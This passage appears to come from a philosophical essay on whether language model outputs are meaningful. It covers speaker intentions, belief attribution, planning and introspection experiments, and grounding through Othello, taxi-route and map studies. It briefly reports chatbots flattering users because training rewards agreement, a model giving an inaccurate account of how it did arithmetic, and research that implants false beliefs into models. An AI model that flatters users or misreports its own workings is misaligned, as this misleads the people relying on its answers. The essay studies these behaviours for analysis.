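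If rules of this kind are enough, it doesn't matter what sort of system produces a sentence. Stone and Stojnić imagine Guinzburg's conversation with three different systems behind it: a crowd of very fast human workers, a simple program that stitches together old passages, and a real chatbot. On their theory, the sentences mean the same in all three cases. They regard this as an advantage because the user's experience would also be the same. But this is a weak objection to their opponents, because Stone and Stojnić themselves accept that a wave could leave marks that look exactly like a word without being one.

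### What defenders of intentions can reply

Many philosophers hold that the speaker's intentions help to determine what words like "she" and "that" refer to. Radulescu (2023), in *Intentionalism and the Natural Interpretation of Discourses*, defends this view against a case similar to the doctor's. A speaker wants to say that Ann is happy, but as she says "She is happy", her arm gets stuck and points at Sue. Stojnić had argued that the speaker has said that Sue is happy. Radulescu replies that the listeners would naturally think so, but that listeners can be wrong, as any theory must allow. If they knew that the speaker had poor control of her arm, he thinks, they would no longer have the impression that she had referred to Sue. Similarly, the nurse acted reasonably on the available evidence, which is enough to excuse the nurse even if the doctor's words were about Mary all along.

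Another reply is that the doctor had more than one intention. In a similar example by David Kaplan, a speaker points, without looking, to the place behind him where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used to hang, and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." Somebody has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American politician. As Tamburini (2024) explains in *Proximal intentions intentionalism*, a defender of intentions can say that the speaker also intended to refer to the picture behind him, and that this intention determined the reference. Similarly, the doctor intended to refer to the patient in Room 9, who was Jane. Tamburini objects that we need a principled reason for choosing which intention determines the reference, and argues that even the most promising principle makes wrong predictions.

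Neither reply works as well for the slip in the quiz, because the sentence about rats is still false even if everyone knows that the contestant was thinking of cats. But a defender of intentions need not claim that words mean whatever we intend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves hold that convention limits what a speaker can mean by a word, so they could say that a speaker's intention only determines which of its conventional meanings a word has.

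Intentions have more of a role in the case of pronouns. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz was reacting to the tickling, "him" is Phil, but if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did to somebody, "him" is Stanley. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence's structure determines the reading. Yet the same words can have either structure, so something must determine which one they have on a given occasion, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate. Stone and Stojnić could answer that the process of producing speech selects a structure as it selects a word. However, the evidence they cite for selection in chatbots is about the senses and grammar of words, not about how clauses relate to one another.

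Other philosophers doubt that such rules exist. Stojnić (2023) reports in *Précis for Context and Coherence* that Kaufmann finds no compelling evidence that relations between clauses directly determine what pronouns refer to. In *Incoherent Meanings*, Devitt suspects that Stojnić's theory confuses what gives words their meaning with how listeners work it out. Neither objection affects "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which contains no pronouns.

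The most serious difficulty for Stone and Stojnić is that all their human speakers were trying to communicate. The doctor wanted to instruct a nurse or remind a child, and the contestant wanted to answer a question in English. These examples show that words can mean something the speaker did not intend, but not that they can mean something when nobody intends anything. Sleep talking is a better test. If someone mutters "The house is on fire" in their sleep, the words seem to be English, and to be false if there is no fire, even though the sleeper isn't trying to tell anybody anything.

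Hattiangadi and Schoubye might say that even the sleeper has an intention of the relevant kind, since they do not require conscious plans. For them, the sleeper has an implicit intention if a thought about houses and fire, made up of the right concepts, explains the words. But that is close to what Stone and Stojnić call selecting words from a mental lexicon. If so little is enough for an intention, a chatbot's lack of conscious plans to communicate does not show that it has no intentions. Whether it has one depends on whether something inside it plays the same role as the sleeper's thought.

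## Do language models have beliefs and intentions?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a fairly low standard for having an intention. They count Sita as intending to talk about an animal if her concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat". They argue that language models do not meet even this standard.

### Tokens and vectors

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument with how software divides text into tokens. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the sequences that occur most often. On English text, it is likely to produce "ea" as a token but not "aa". Because the method goes by frequency, tokens often don't match the smallest units of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model loses information about meaning before it computes anything.

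They add that "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for an animal or for sports equipment, so the vector cannot be a concept of either. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans once software has turned them into tokens. They say a model therefore has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode English or the brain activity of a fish. Any implicit beliefs it has must be about which tokens go together.

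The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, later layers add information from the preceding text, so "bat" gets a different vector after a mention of caves than after a mention of baseball.

Later layers can also recover meaning that the tokens do not show. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal numbers. Researchers label it by looking at which texts activate it, and they can strengthen or suppress it. The French word "contraire" enters the model in several pieces, but it activated features that also respond to other languages. The researchers then asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt.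 The model output a synonym in all three languages.

The point about the fish also seems to imply that people can't see or hear. Nerve cells from the eye and the ear send similar electrical pulses, and no pulse is labeled with its source.

Two parts of the argument still hold. If "A bat is stuck in the window" opens a conversation, no earlier text distinguishes the two senses of "bat", so there may be no fact about which one the model's "bat" has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. Different vectors for the two senses do not by themselves make one of them about animals. But this second problem is about what makes any internal state represent something, and no longer has much to do with tokens.

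### Does optimising a score rule out intentions?

Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, although they think the outputs are meaningful. Developers often post-train a chatbot with a reward model, a program trained on people's rankings to score each reply. The reward model scores texts and might simply give certain words higher scores, whereas a speaker wants to get a particular proposition across. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A flattering chatbot might output "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because "yes" scores well whatever follows it.

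Stone and Stojnić also argue that having an intention differs from choosing whatever scores best. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman hold that intending something means committing to it, which limits what one then considers. Someone who has decided to take the nine o'clock train stops comparing trains, and may miss a better one. It isn't clear that a chatbot trained to maximise a score ever commits itself to anything. Newer systems may look up documents or write out their reasoning before replying, but Stone and Stojnić think the same reward model still guides the choice of reply.

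However, a reward model is normally used only during training, not when the chatbot replies to a user. We can't tell what the trained model does internally from what the reward model scored, or from the fact that the model was trained on tokens. Some training also rewards content more directly. When a program checks a model's answers to arithmetic problems, "0.5" and "1/2" can get the same reward, though they are different strings. The best way to find out whether models commit themselves to anything is to look inside them, as researchers have done with rhyming poems.

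### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that anything whose behaviour this assumption predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires makes accurate predictions, covers many different situations and is easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but it doesn't help us predict when an apple will want to fall. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" is better because it lets us predict that she will want less coffee after several cups and may want more tomorrow, which nobody could work out from the physics of her atoms.

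People can also be wrong about which systems have beliefs. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned users' statements into questions by matching simple patterns, and users felt as though they were talking to somebody sympathetic. But the patterns explain ELIZA's replies, including its mistakes, better than beliefs would. Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist can reasonably say that beliefs explain current models' replies better than the models' calculations do, since nobody can predict a reply by working through those calculations.

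In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which players try to identify a hidden werewolf, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

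For decisions with a stated threshold, their formula was

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), τ is the probability above which the model ought to act, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's answers. Suppose that α is 0, β is 3, and the instruction is to test any patient with more than a one-in-three chance of disease. If z is 0.5, the formula gives an 89% chance that the model will recommend the test. If z is 0.2, the chance is 11%.

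For the most capable models, predictions based on a single number ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of instruction and domains not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This result counts against one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. They point out that software picks tokens partly at random, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita chooses at random only between different ways of saying the same thing. Smolin and Wilder left the randomness on, and capable models' answers were still consistent with one another. It is also hard to describe z as a belief about tokens, because z predicts a number in one reply, a "yes" in another and a bet in a third. All three concern the patient's chance of having kidney disease.

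An interpretationist can fairly call this a belief. Other philosophers may not, because a simple program that calculated a risk score and converted it into 16 kinds of answer would pass the kidney test perfectly. An interpretationist could reply that such a program can't play werewolf, so attributing beliefs to it explains much less. In any case, the test concerns only belief, which can exist without an intention to communicate it, as when a doctor is sure that a patient is ill but doesn't intend to tell anybody.

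### Do models act on stable goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein think language models have internal representations, but they hold that beliefs and desires must also produce stable dispositions to act. They leave open whether language models have such dispositions. Their main worry is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to identify any goal it is pursuing. They are not worried that a chatbot can produce only text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires.

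They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to the first reply. They let a model reason for a while, then questioned several copies that shared this reasoning, and found that its beliefs had changed along the way. It can therefore be useful to attribute beliefs to a particular conversation. As for the second reply, a goal of pleasing the user would not rule out an intention to communicate, since a flatterer who insincerely calls an essay stunning still means that it is stunning.

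Agents that write software provide better evidence of goals. They divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this striking but list reasons for caution: users set the goals, the agents start each session without memories, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies with no clear priorities. The first two reasons seem weak. An employee following instructions acts intentionally, and so does a person with amnesia trying to finish a sentence. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because an agent that drops its goal when somebody rewords the request may never have had it.

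### The "whole hog" argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think all this testing starts in the wrong place. Their argument has two premises. The first is a plain observation: ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers it. The second is that mental states come in a network:

- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
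- Anything that knows things believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions.
- Anything that performs actions has intentions, and therefore goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They think it is enough for each step in the argument to be reasonable, and they don't claim that the links hold by the nature of the mind. The same standard applies to people, whose beliefs we recognise without examining their neurons.

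Cappelen and Dever persuasively answer some popular objections. Calling ChatGPT "just autocomplete" is like calling a hundred-dollar bill just linen and cotton. Its mistakes don't show that it has no mind either, since small children also make things up and give irrelevant answers.

The weak point is the word "answers", which has two senses. In one sense, a station ticket machine answers when it displays the fare to a passenger's chosen destination. ChatGPT clearly does at least this, but it doesn't follow that either has intentions. In a fuller sense, to answer is to perform a speech act, which requires an intention, but a sceptic will deny that we can simply observe ChatGPT doing that. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we trust such observations about people. However, people who used ELIZA made similar observations and were wrong. Observation is a reasonable place to start, but we need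 some way to tell ChatGPT from ELIZA, so we still need the tests.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from the same 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, in which a model picks one word after another and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line, from planning, in which it selects "rabbit" in advance and builds the line towards it.

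Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had output any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line breaks of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word, usually changing the rest of the line to suit it. In the carrot poem, this kind of intervention worked only at the line break. So something fixed at the line break limited the words that followed, which is at least a simple form of the commitment that Stone and Stojnić doubted a chatbot could have.

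It isn't clear how common this is. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The others relied on the earlier word they had to rhyme with. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no such plan in several small models, while *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models of various sizes. These studies used different models and methods, so their results need not conflict. They do show that finding a word encoded in advance is weaker evidence of planning than changing the word and seeing the line change.

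Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied that stricter standard to a simpler case in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" only if the next word will be "accountant" or another word that begins with a vowel. The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) usually got this right, and the smallest Qwen-3 models never did. In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an". Suppressing those features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. Yet the same models did little planning when they completed couplets.

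In a Spanish version, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo", the active features were ones that respond to the English word "octopus". This suggests that the model had selected something closer to a concept than to the Spanish word it was about to output, though it might have selected the English word.

A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is a plan about text, and a poet may have one without wanting anybody to believe anything about rabbits. The accountant case is closer to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, because a state connected with accountants causes the model's choice of words, much as Sita's concept of the animal causes hers. But that state still isn't an intention to inform anyone.

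### Implanted beliefs

If models have beliefs, it should be possible to change them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that treated a false fact as true. The training worked best when the documents stated the false fact directly and agreed with one another. It mattered much less whether they looked realistic or came from a credible source, which is one way the models differ from a careful reader.

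*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that requires fewer resources, which trains a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than telling an ordinary model to accept them, but the trained model tended to give way when users argued with it, more than models trained on documents about a single fact did. A model can therefore repeat a claim without defending it. Whether it defends the claim is useful evidence about belief, but doesn't show that it intends to share that belief, since a person can hold a belief stubbornly and never mean to share it.

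### "Did you mean to say that?"

A model's account of its intentions is poor evidence of them, because the model learned to produce such accounts from text in which people describe theirs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, it output that it had added the ones and carried the 1. Its internal computation had instead estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two.

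Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, checked such reports by inserting a known concept into a model's internal states and asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best of the models tested, and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply himself. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When he had also inserted the concept of bread into its internal states *before* the reply, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Inserting the concept afterwards did not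 have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on an earlier state that predicted the word, as a person's answer might depend on remembering what they were about to say.

Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge such reports involve. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes inserting 821 concepts into two other models, which often detected that something was there but named the wrong concept. One model guessed "apple" in 75% of its wrong answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise cites evidence that detecting a concept and identifying it are separate processes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether the models represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) favours the view that models process information about their states before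 reporting it.

Whether language models have intentions doesn't depend on the outcome. A toddler who asks for juice has an intention but may be unable to describe it. The "bread" experiment matters because it identifies a state that comes before the output and that the model later treats as its intention. But the state concerns a single word, and nothing in the experiment connects it with an effect on the listener.

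### Intending to tell somebody something

Grice described an intention to communicate as aimed at what someone else will think or do. Stone and Stojnić point out that reward models learn the preferences of many raters, not the attitudes of the current user, and that researchers dispute whether chatbots track what people believe.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon 2026) gives some evidence that models represent what a user wants. People who share a finished project may want recognition or a critique, and Kwon could tell from the internal states of six models which one the sender wanted. Three of the six often critiqued the project even when the sender wanted recognition. However, this evidence concerns the model as a hearer, and a hearer can recognize someone else's intention without having intentions of its own.

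The best evidence so far for treating the model as a speaker is its behaviour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers which train goes there, wants to answer truthfully, and says to take the F train. They say nothing like this happens in a language model. But if we assume that a chatbot intends to tell the user about the F train, we can predict that it will give the same route in Spanish if the user writes in Spanish, put it more simply if the user is confused, and look for another route if the user needs a lift at the station. Current chatbots usually do these things. The assumed intention is therefore a good explanation by Lederman and Mahowald's criteria, so an interpretationist has reason to say that the chatbot intends to communicate.

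To test for intentions, someone who thinks they must be internal states would need to change the model's representation of what the user already knows, without changing the text, and see whether the model adjusts its reply so that the user ends up with the same information. None of the experiments on rhymes, implanted facts or inserted concepts does this. Even a positive result would not satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye unless the states involved were really about the user and the F train.

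## Do a model's internal states stand for things in the world?

A state inside a chatbot could cause it to recommend the F train without being about the F train, just as a short circuit can ring a doorbell without being about a visitor. So anyone who credits a model with beliefs or intentions about the world needs to explain what makes an internal state stand for something outside the system. Philosophers have developed accounts of this mainly for brains. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (first circulated in 2023, published in final form in 2026), applies the most influential kind of account to language models.

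Coelho Mollo and Millière ask of vectors what Harnad asked of symbols, which is how they can be about things like cities or trains unless people interpret them that way. They answer that some of a model's states are about such things, and that the sentences those states help to produce then have intrinsic meaning too. They don't claim that models understand anything. They think a model's states may be like a nerve cell, which can represent an edge without understanding edges.

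### Five things called grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five things. In the case of the word "dog", they are:

- **Referential grounding:** a connection between the word and dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding:** a connection between the word and stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of a dog.
- **Relational grounding:** a connection between the word and other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
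- **Communicative grounding:** the work two speakers do to make sure they are using "dog" in the same way.
- **Epistemic grounding:** a connection between the word and facts about dogs in a database or similar store.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. For example, Harnad wanted to connect symbols to sensory images, but that leaves open what makes a stored image an image *of a dog*. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

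Rhee agrees that relations among words are not enough, but doesn't think we can set them aside. A text-trained model has nothing else to work with. If any of its states refer to things, they do so through the relations that people's dealings with the world have left in language. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) raises the more radical objection that any account of referential grounding is just more language and so cannot supply the contact with the world that it describes. This seems to ask too much of a theory. An account of grounding doesn't have to supply that contact to help us work out which systems have it.

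### What makes a cell an edge detector

Some cells in the primary visual cortex fire when there is an edge in a certain part of the scene. Because edges cause this firing, it carries information about them, as smoke carries information about fire. But carrying information can't be enough for representation, because every effect carries information about its causes.

The rest of the system must also use the cell's activity because of the information it carries. Other areas of the brain work out shapes from edges, and the animal uses the shapes to find food. These conditions are still not enough, because a representation must also be able to be wrong. If the cell stood for whatever made it fire, it would be right every time it fired.

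The next condition, which allows for error, is that the cell has the *function* of carrying the information. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. On the dominant theory in the philosophy of biology, that is why pumping is the heart's function. A state or trait has a selected function when evolution or learning kept it because of something it did in the past. Edge cells have the function of detecting edges because earlier cells of this kind helped animals by detecting edges.

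Something can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does, so a cell whose function is to detect something can misrepresent. In the Kanizsa illusion, people look at three black discs with wedges missing and see a white triangle whose sides aren't drawn. Edge cells become active where there is no edge, and this is an error because their function is still to detect edges. A detector could even be wrong most of the time. If missing one predator is fatal, an animal does well to have a predator detector that gives many false alarms.

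### The link through human writers

Externalists hold that people can refer to things they have never encountered, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states can do the same. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, and a model is likewise connected to it through the people who wrote its training text. Even word order can preserve information about the world. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's coming, seeing and conquering in the order they happened.

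Williams (2025) raises a difficulty for this idea in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* People often mention coconuts when there are none in sight, including past and imaginary ones, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is present. This is a good reason not to treat anything in a text-trained model as a coconut detector. But the model's states may still carry information about what coconuts are like. If coconuts had been soft and blue, people would have written different things about them, and training would have produced different weights.

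### Two ways for a state to acquire a function

The condition about function is harder to meet. Training is a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever in the model reduces the error. But in pre-training the error measures only how well the model predicts tokens, which suggests that predicting tokens is all its states are for. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this may be only a state's immediate function, and that it can serve a further one, as a taxi driver turns the steering wheel to reach the station.

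Their main argument concerns post-training. Suppose raters always prefer the more accurate of two answers, such as "Canberra" over "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. If an internal state leads the model to output "Canberra" because it carries information about which city is the capital, training strengthens the state for carrying that information. The state then has the function of tracking a fact about Australia. The model can still hallucinate, because a state can have a function without always performing it.

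Grindrod objects that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to give models meaning, since their capabilities come from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that capability and meaning are separate questions. Many simple animals have states that represent things, and a very capable system could have none. I think they are right, but two problems remain.

Training of this kind rewards answers that raters prefer, and raters make mistakes. Chatbots' tendency to flatter suggests that training sometimes selects for states that track what people like to hear. The facts are a much more plausible explanation of which states survive when raters check answers against reference books, or when a program runs the model's code to see whether it works. Ratings also cover only some topics. Nobody has rated answers about most villages in Spain, so it isn't obvious that states concerning those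 villages have acquired a function in this way.

The second argument, which Coelho Mollo and Millière present as more controversial, concerns pre-training alone. A situation can be described in many ways. A thousand reports of a football match may share hardly any sentences, but they all depend on the score. A model of limited size can predict the reports better by tracking the score than by memorising sentences, so training should favour an internal state that tracks the score. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is most likely in restricted domains, such as board games, where strict rules govern the text.

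On both arguments, what a state represents depends on its history, just as externalists think a word's reference does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained model's random weights happened to match a trained chatbot's, the untrained model's states would represent nothing, though even a little further training could begin to give those states functions.

### Cameras and robot bodies

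If text can give a model's states functions that concern the world, then images and bodies are not necessary for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and bodies are not sufficient for it. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. In another system, RT-2, the developers trained the model itself on robot actions, which could select for states that track the objects the robot has to move.

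Their argument about CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is less convincing. They doubt that its states represent anything beyond pictures and captions, because its training rewarded only the matching. But pre-training on text also rewards only the prediction of tokens. If tracking the score is an efficient way to predict football reports, tracking which animal is in a photograph seems an efficient way to match the photograph to its caption. We would need a further reason to think that only training on text can select for states about the world.

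Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2026 that the most interesting cases are now systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the position of the robot's body and its actions. They think this training selects for some internal states because those states help bring about a result in the world.

### A board inside the model

The best-known experiments on pre-training use the game of Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move can turn over the opponent's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters, only on such lists. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

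The researchers used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact, such as who owns a square, from a model's internal vectors. The probes could recover the board, but this showed only that the vectors carried the information. So the researchers also changed the vectors to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

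In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the model's way of encoding the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, not as black or white. They could control its predictions by adding and subtracting vectors. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that all of them learned the layout of the board.

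*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a comparison to show why these results impress people. Suppose you are playing Othello and calling out your moves, and a bird outside begins to call out legal moves of its own. You go to look and find two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. If moving a seed also changed the bird's next call, it would be hard to deny that the bird was using the seeds to keep track of the game.

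Othello-GPT's board states therefore carry information, and the model uses them. Training plausibly kept them because they helped to predict legal moves. But a computer generated most of the games, so most had no physical board, only a position that followed by rule from the moves. The experiments show that a model can track something its tokens don't state, but not that it can track physical objects such as coconuts.

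### Maps of places and dates

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something closer to the ordinary world in Llama-2 and Pythia, which had trained on general text. They gave the models names of landmarks and events, and trained linear probes to recover where and when each belonged. A linear probe predicts latitude, for example, with a single weighted sum of the numbers in a vector h:

latitude ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

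The probes could recover locations and dates. According to Williams, the activity that an event's name produced along a certain direction fell between the activity for earlier events and the activity for later ones.

A match of this kind is not yet a representation, just as the damp patch in the shape of Spain doesn't represent Spain. Williams argues that the system must also exploit the match, so that its success at some task depends on how good the match is. Rats, for example, have "place cells", each of which is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections. In several models of how animals plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If a language model doesn't exploit its map, the match could be a coincidence, or the states could track something else with a similar structure. People mention Madrid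 with Toledo more often than with Tokyo, so a model that tracked only which names occur together might contain a rough map of Spain without using it as one.

### A world or a set of shortcuts?

A model might also predict very well without learning what lies behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, compare this with the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the orbits of planets, but it was Newton who explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance:

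F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet. A model that already worked with masses and distances should have learned the rule easily, but this one predicted the forces badly. The researchers looked for a formula to fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. A comparison program given the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law every time.

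Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained models on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. Learning the game apparently made the transformer no more likely to rely on the board position, though some other kinds of network did improve. When they trained models to output the board itself, the boards often contained errors that did not change which moves were legal. They suggest that the models group boards by the moves they allow.

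These results limit what we can say the models represent, but they don't show that the models represent nothing. Kepler thought about planets without knowing Newton's theory. Likewise, an internal state could track a planet's position even if nothing in the model tracks force. The Othello results are also compatible with the earlier experiments, since a model can use its representation of the board to choose moves but fail to use it for an unfamiliar task.

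### A taxi in the wrong place

Judging a model only by its behaviour can be misleading. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan, then reconstructed a map of the city from the turns the models produced. The best model's turns were legal 99% of the time, but the reconstructed map was badly jumbled, and they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside that model and found an accurate map.

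For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the model's vectors that the taxi was there, with an accuracy of at least 90%. To find out whether the model used this information, they edited its vector h as follows:

h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

The edit subtracts the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection, X, and adds the pattern for another intersection, T. In 200 test scenes, the model then chose the turn that leads from T to the destination 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time with patterns for random intersections. A linear probe also recovered latitude and longitude from the patterns, with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses those coordinates. By Williams's standard, there is good evidence that the model represents the taxi's position, but not yet that it represents latitude.

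The map has 4,516 intersections, and the model's patterns for them overlap. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the true position can become so weak that the pattern for a wrong intersection dominates, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is. This looks like misrepresentation. If training selected the state for tracking the taxi's position, then the state has failed to perform its function, as edge cells do in the Kanizsa illusion. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

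The model also gives similar patterns to intersections that allow the same turns, so confusing two of them often does no harm. This resembles the grouping that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello, but here the model also has an accurate map. It may also illustrate Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that what a model's states represent need not match human concepts. For this model, "intersection where one can go north or east" may be a more natural category than "Times Square".

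However, the accurate map depended on the training data, which consisted of random walks through the city. In an equally large model trained on slightly varied shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 17.1% of intersections with the same accuracy. So we can't assume that a chatbot has a good internal map of a topic just because such a map would help it predict text.

### Selection for text or for the world

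One can accept the results of all these experiments and still hold that training selects states only for what they reveal about text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory of selected functions to an algorithm that produces word vectors, and concludes that the vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the vector for "tea" describes which words appear near the word "tea", not the drink.

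Umeå University's announcement of a talk by Mallory, *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, an early method without attention or post-training. The conclusion seems right for Word2Vec, which learns from the words that occur near one another, but it may not hold for everything in a chatbot. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. The vectors that enter a model's first layer could describe the contexts of words, while states in later layers track a taxi.

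Cases in which the text and the world disagree help show what training selects for. Suppose that most writers credit Voltaire with a remark he never made. Pre-training will favour states that help the model predict "Voltaire", and a state that led it to output the real author's name would usually increase the error. In the Othello data, the moves and the board never disagree, so we can't use the game to determine whether training selects for tracking the text or the world. On most ordinary subjects, the truth explains much of what people write, so states that track it may survive pre-training anyway. But where the text and the world disagree, the argument from post-training is stronger, because raters who check the facts will mark down a popular falsehood.

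The evidence about function also has a gap. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish what a mechanism contributes now from why training kept it. In a pilot study of word vectors, they found evidence that a mechanism contributed to performance, but could not establish that training had kept it for that reason. The experiments on Othello boards and taxis have the same limitation, since editing a trained model shows only what its states do now. Beckmann and colleagues went a little further by following one model through training, and found that it became better at long routes and detours as its position tracking developed. A more direct test would train a model on data in which tracking the position brings no advantage and check whether the state still appears.

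### Correcting mistakes

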